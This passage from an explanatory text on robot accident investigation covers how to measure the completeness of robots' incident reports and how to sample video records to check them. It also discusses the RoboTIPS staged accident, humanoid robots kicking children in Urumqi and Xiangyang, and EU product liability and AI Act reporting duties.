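A claim that the evidence contradicts may come from a faulty sensor, like the thermometer here, or from software that recognised the fall too late, so the investigator has to look for the cause separately. Claims that can't be checked should stay in their own category, because counting them as confirmed would let a maker improve its score by recording less.

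This method can't reveal what the robot left out, because it starts from the robot's own words. The account above, for example, never mentions the scald. To find omissions, the investigator has to list the events in the reference record and look for each one in the report.

### Nine missing violations

One incident can't show how dependable a robot's reports are in general. Suppose the reference record for a year shows 40 violations, and the robot reported 34, of which 31 were real.

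- Share found: 31 / 40 = 77.5%, or about 78%
- Share correct: 31 / 34 = 91.2%, or about 91%

The robot missed nine violations and reported three that didn't happen. For a harm rule, the nine omissions usually matter more than the 91% a maker would prefer to advertise. The family can dismiss a false report after a few minutes with the video, but if the robot never reports a hot cup in shaking hands, nobody knows that anything needs fixing, and it may happen again the next day.

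False reports still cause problems. A robot that reported all of its 1,000 handovers as violations would catch every real violation, but only 4% of its reports would be correct, and the family would soon stop reading them. In a care home that suspends a robot after every reported near miss, three false reports could also leave residents without help they depend on.

With only 40 violations, the share the robot finds in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, so a new software version that finds 34 out of 40 isn't clearly better. Both scores also treat a lukewarm spill and a serious scald alike, so the investigator should list the nine omissions by severity. She should also check the three "false" reports herself before counting them against the robot, since the reference record may have missed something.

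### How much of the record to check

Nobody can watch a year of video to find every omission, so the investigator checks a sample. She might divide the record into ten-minute periods and choose some at random. If 5% of the periods contain an omission, each one she picks has a 95% chance of containing none. The chance that *n* periods all contain none is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one omission, she needs

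**0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4**

She therefore has to check 59 periods, about ten hours of video, if she recognises every omission she sees. If she recognises only four out of five, she detects omissions at a rate of 4% rather than 5% and has to check 74 periods.

The work grows quickly as omissions become rarer.

| Periods with an omission | Periods to check | Video to watch |
|---|---|---|
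| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

For rare events, she should look where violations are most likely. Suppose 10 of 10,000 periods contain an omission, and 8 of those 10 are among the 160 periods in which the robot served a hot drink. The rate in that group is 5%, so checking 59 of its periods is again enough. Other good targets are spikes in contact force, protective stops, "undecided" verdicts, gaps in the log, and the first days after an update.

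Targeted sampling can't show how common omissions are overall, and it will never find the two omissions in periods without hot drinks, so the investigator should add some random periods. She should also choose her targets from records that the planner didn't write, because a planner that failed to recognise a violation won't have flagged the moment it happened.

### A staged accident in Bristol

RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robots, planned to rehearse an entire accident investigation. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out the procedure, which the researchers believed to be the first of its kind for accidents between people and robots. The rehearsal builds on Winfield's story of the grandmother who collapsed and whose robot never called for help. It is set in a studio flat used for assisted living research at the Bristol Robotics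 Laboratory.

| Role | Who plays it | What they know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| User, aged 85 and living alone | An actor | Her part in the accident |
| Neighbour | Somebody with no robotics background | That this is a role play about robots in assisted living, but not that there will be an accident |
| Paramedic | A healthcare professional with no robotics background | That this is a role play about such robots |
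| Investigators | Specialists in accident investigation, assistive robots, and housing or healthcare, with nobody from the project | Nothing until their briefing |

The accident is physically staged so that the ethical black box records realistic data. The neighbour finds the user, the paramedic attends as on a normal call, and both can talk to her freely before she leaves for "hospital". They then write statements, and somebody photographs the scene. The investigators receive the statements and the black box data, spend one day on site, and present preliminary findings while the project team films them.

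The recorder would probably hold the robot's video, voice recordings, and internal states, such as its estimate of the user's condition. From these, investigators could tell whether the robot missed the fall or detected it and failed to call. Sensors in the flat might provide information about where the user was, which a recorder that covers only the robot could miss. The witnesses can describe how they found her and what the robot was doing when they arrived. Their statements would also show what people assume about a robot at the scene of an accident, which Winkle and colleagues wanted to study.

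The plan includes no results. The Next Web reported in 2022 that the team was testing recorders in simulated accidents, but it gave no findings and warned that somebody still has to interpret the data. For instance, if a care robot doesn't respond to a call for help, a loud fan may have drowned out the voice, or the robot may have misunderstood the words.

In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, project researchers Webb, Jirotka and colleagues want robots to be able to explain their actions, but they don't consider these explanations neutral. Investigators should weigh them against what witnesses and experts say. Webb and colleagues also expect the recorder's data to differ between two runs of the same scenario, because people never behave exactly the same way. One staged accident would therefore show little about how well the method works in general.

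Staging also removes much of what makes real investigations hard. The actor has no real injuries for a doctor to examine. No maker has a reason to withhold the log, and no lawyer tells the witnesses to stay silent. The neighbour knows that the role play is about robots and will probably watch the robot more closely than a real neighbour would. The great advantage of staging is that the organisers know what happened, so they can score the investigators' findings, and any account the robot gives, against the truth.

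### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the stomach. A widely shared video shows the kick. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), places it in the amusement park of the city's botanical garden and confirms that no barrier separated the robot from the many children watching. The boy doubled over in pain but had no serious injuries, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), and his parents reported the kick to the police.

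Most of the other details come from only a few original sources. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) takes the parent's account from the Chinese newspaper Dahe Bao. So does 林's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*, on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Many articles repeating one parent's statement still count as one piece of evidence.

Even the robot's model is slightly uncertain. Sing Tao Headline identifies it as a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says only that it was likely a G1. The serial number would show which model it was.

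The main dispute is over what started the kick. The parent said the park's manager was operating the robot, and *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), repeats this. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes such shows as displays of programmed moves. A social media user quoted in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* asks people to assume the robot was autonomous, which is not evidence that it was. Dahe Bao phoned the park to ask, but somebody hung up.

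The first two accounts are compatible, because an operator can press a button that starts a programmed kick. The record that could settle the matter is a log of the commands the robot received, with the time of each, together with the list of programmed routines. The log might show one of these patterns:

| Commands before the kick | What they would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Kick", half a second earlier | The operator chose the kick with a child in range |
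| "Start show", two minutes earlier | The robot followed a fixed routine, and nobody stopped it |
| None that could explain the kick | A fault, or a decision by the robot's own software |

None of the articles mentions a command log, and it is unclear whether anybody saved one. If one exists, a second video showing the operator's hands would help to confirm it.

The accounts also differ on what the robot did next. Sing Tao Headline reports that it stopped performing at once and moved back. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης πολεμικών τεχνών* reports that it stumbled backwards, regained its balance and carried on with the show. Both may describe the same few seconds from clips of different lengths, so the full, unedited video would probably show what the robot did.

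Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons, which seems too low for this kick. If the foot has an effective mass of 3 kg and the boy weighs 20 kg, the formula with the chest stiffness used for the contact limits gives 100 N at only 0.39 m/s. The abdomen is softer, so the speed would be somewhat higher, but a spinning kick is surely much faster than that. Joint speeds from the robot's log would allow a better estimate.

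The closest thing to a self-report was a joke video the park posted, in which the robot wore a sign blaming its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng. The accompanying text, written as if by the robot, admitted to kicking the child by accident. People at the park presumably wrote it. The post supports the claim that the kick happened, which the other video already shows, but it doesn't show who was operating the robot. The parent thought the park would probably have denied the incident if another parent hadn't supplied evidence.

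An earlier case left less doubt about who was steering the robot. On 12 November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports her mother saying that the museum's surveillance video shows staff steering the robot towards the children. The mother said the robot took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun round while the girl stood still. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance.

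The case remained unsettled even though it was known who was steering the robot. The operator was still in training, and the family repeatedly asked for proof of qualifications and training records, but 中国新闻周刊 reports that they received none. Nine months after the kick, the family was asking for 150,000 yuan. The company that ran the robot had offered 20,000 yuan on top of medical costs, as humanitarian aid rather than compensation it was liable for.

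### Who can obtain the evidence

The robot's maker usually has the easiest access to the evidence, because it holds the software versions, the remote-control records and often the keys to the log. It also has the most to lose from what they show. Police can generally seize a robot if they suspect a crime, and product safety authorities can demand the maker's records. An injured person starts with her own photographs, medical records and witnesses. In the European Union, she can also request a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and the company must normally respond within a month. That copy may not include the robot's commands or software versions.

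The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will soon give her a stronger right to evidence. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Robots sold before then stay under the 1985 rules, which contain no comparable duty to disclose evidence. Member states have to write the Directive into their own laws, so claimants need to check the national version.

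Under the Directive, software counts as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which matters when a robot produces ten gigabytes of joint readings a day. The maker can also ask for relevant evidence from the claimant.

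Article 10 tells the court when to presume what she would otherwise have to prove. It presumes that the robot was defective in any of these cases:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the case is so technically complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

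For the scald, a photograph of the burn, the hospital's notes and the thermometer test would probably make the claim plausible. If the maker then withheld the log against a court order, the court would presume a defect. But a maker can't disclose images that the robot has overwritten or never saved. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, help if the law required the product to have a means of logging, because a product without one counts as breaking a mandatory safety requirement. If no law required a log, it is less clear how a court would treat its absence.

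The Directive would cover only part of a case like the girl's in Xiangyang, even if it applied in China. An operator's mistake isn't a defect in the robot, and the missing training records concern the operator, so her family would need ordinary negligence law for that part of the case. They could still argue, in a claim against the maker, that a robot is defective if it carries out a high kick without checking whether a child is in range.

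Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. The first report may be incomplete, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify a delay.

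Under the same article, the provider must investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Installing a new planner on the robot the morning after the scald could break this rule.

Article 73 won't apply directly to robots that count as machinery, because Regulation 2026/1744 left such duties to the Machinery Regulation, which is due to include them by 2 August 2028. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation already requires makers to notify the authorities of accidents in which a consumer product killed someone or seriously harmed their health.

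The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm to a person's health, or one of a few other outcomes such as serious damage to property. A near miss doesn't qualify, and a kick like the one in Urumqi probably wouldn't either, because the boy recovered quickly. If it had hit him in the face, the provider would probably have had to report it. An authority that wants to learn about such kicks before one seriously injures a child will need a separate duty to report near misses.
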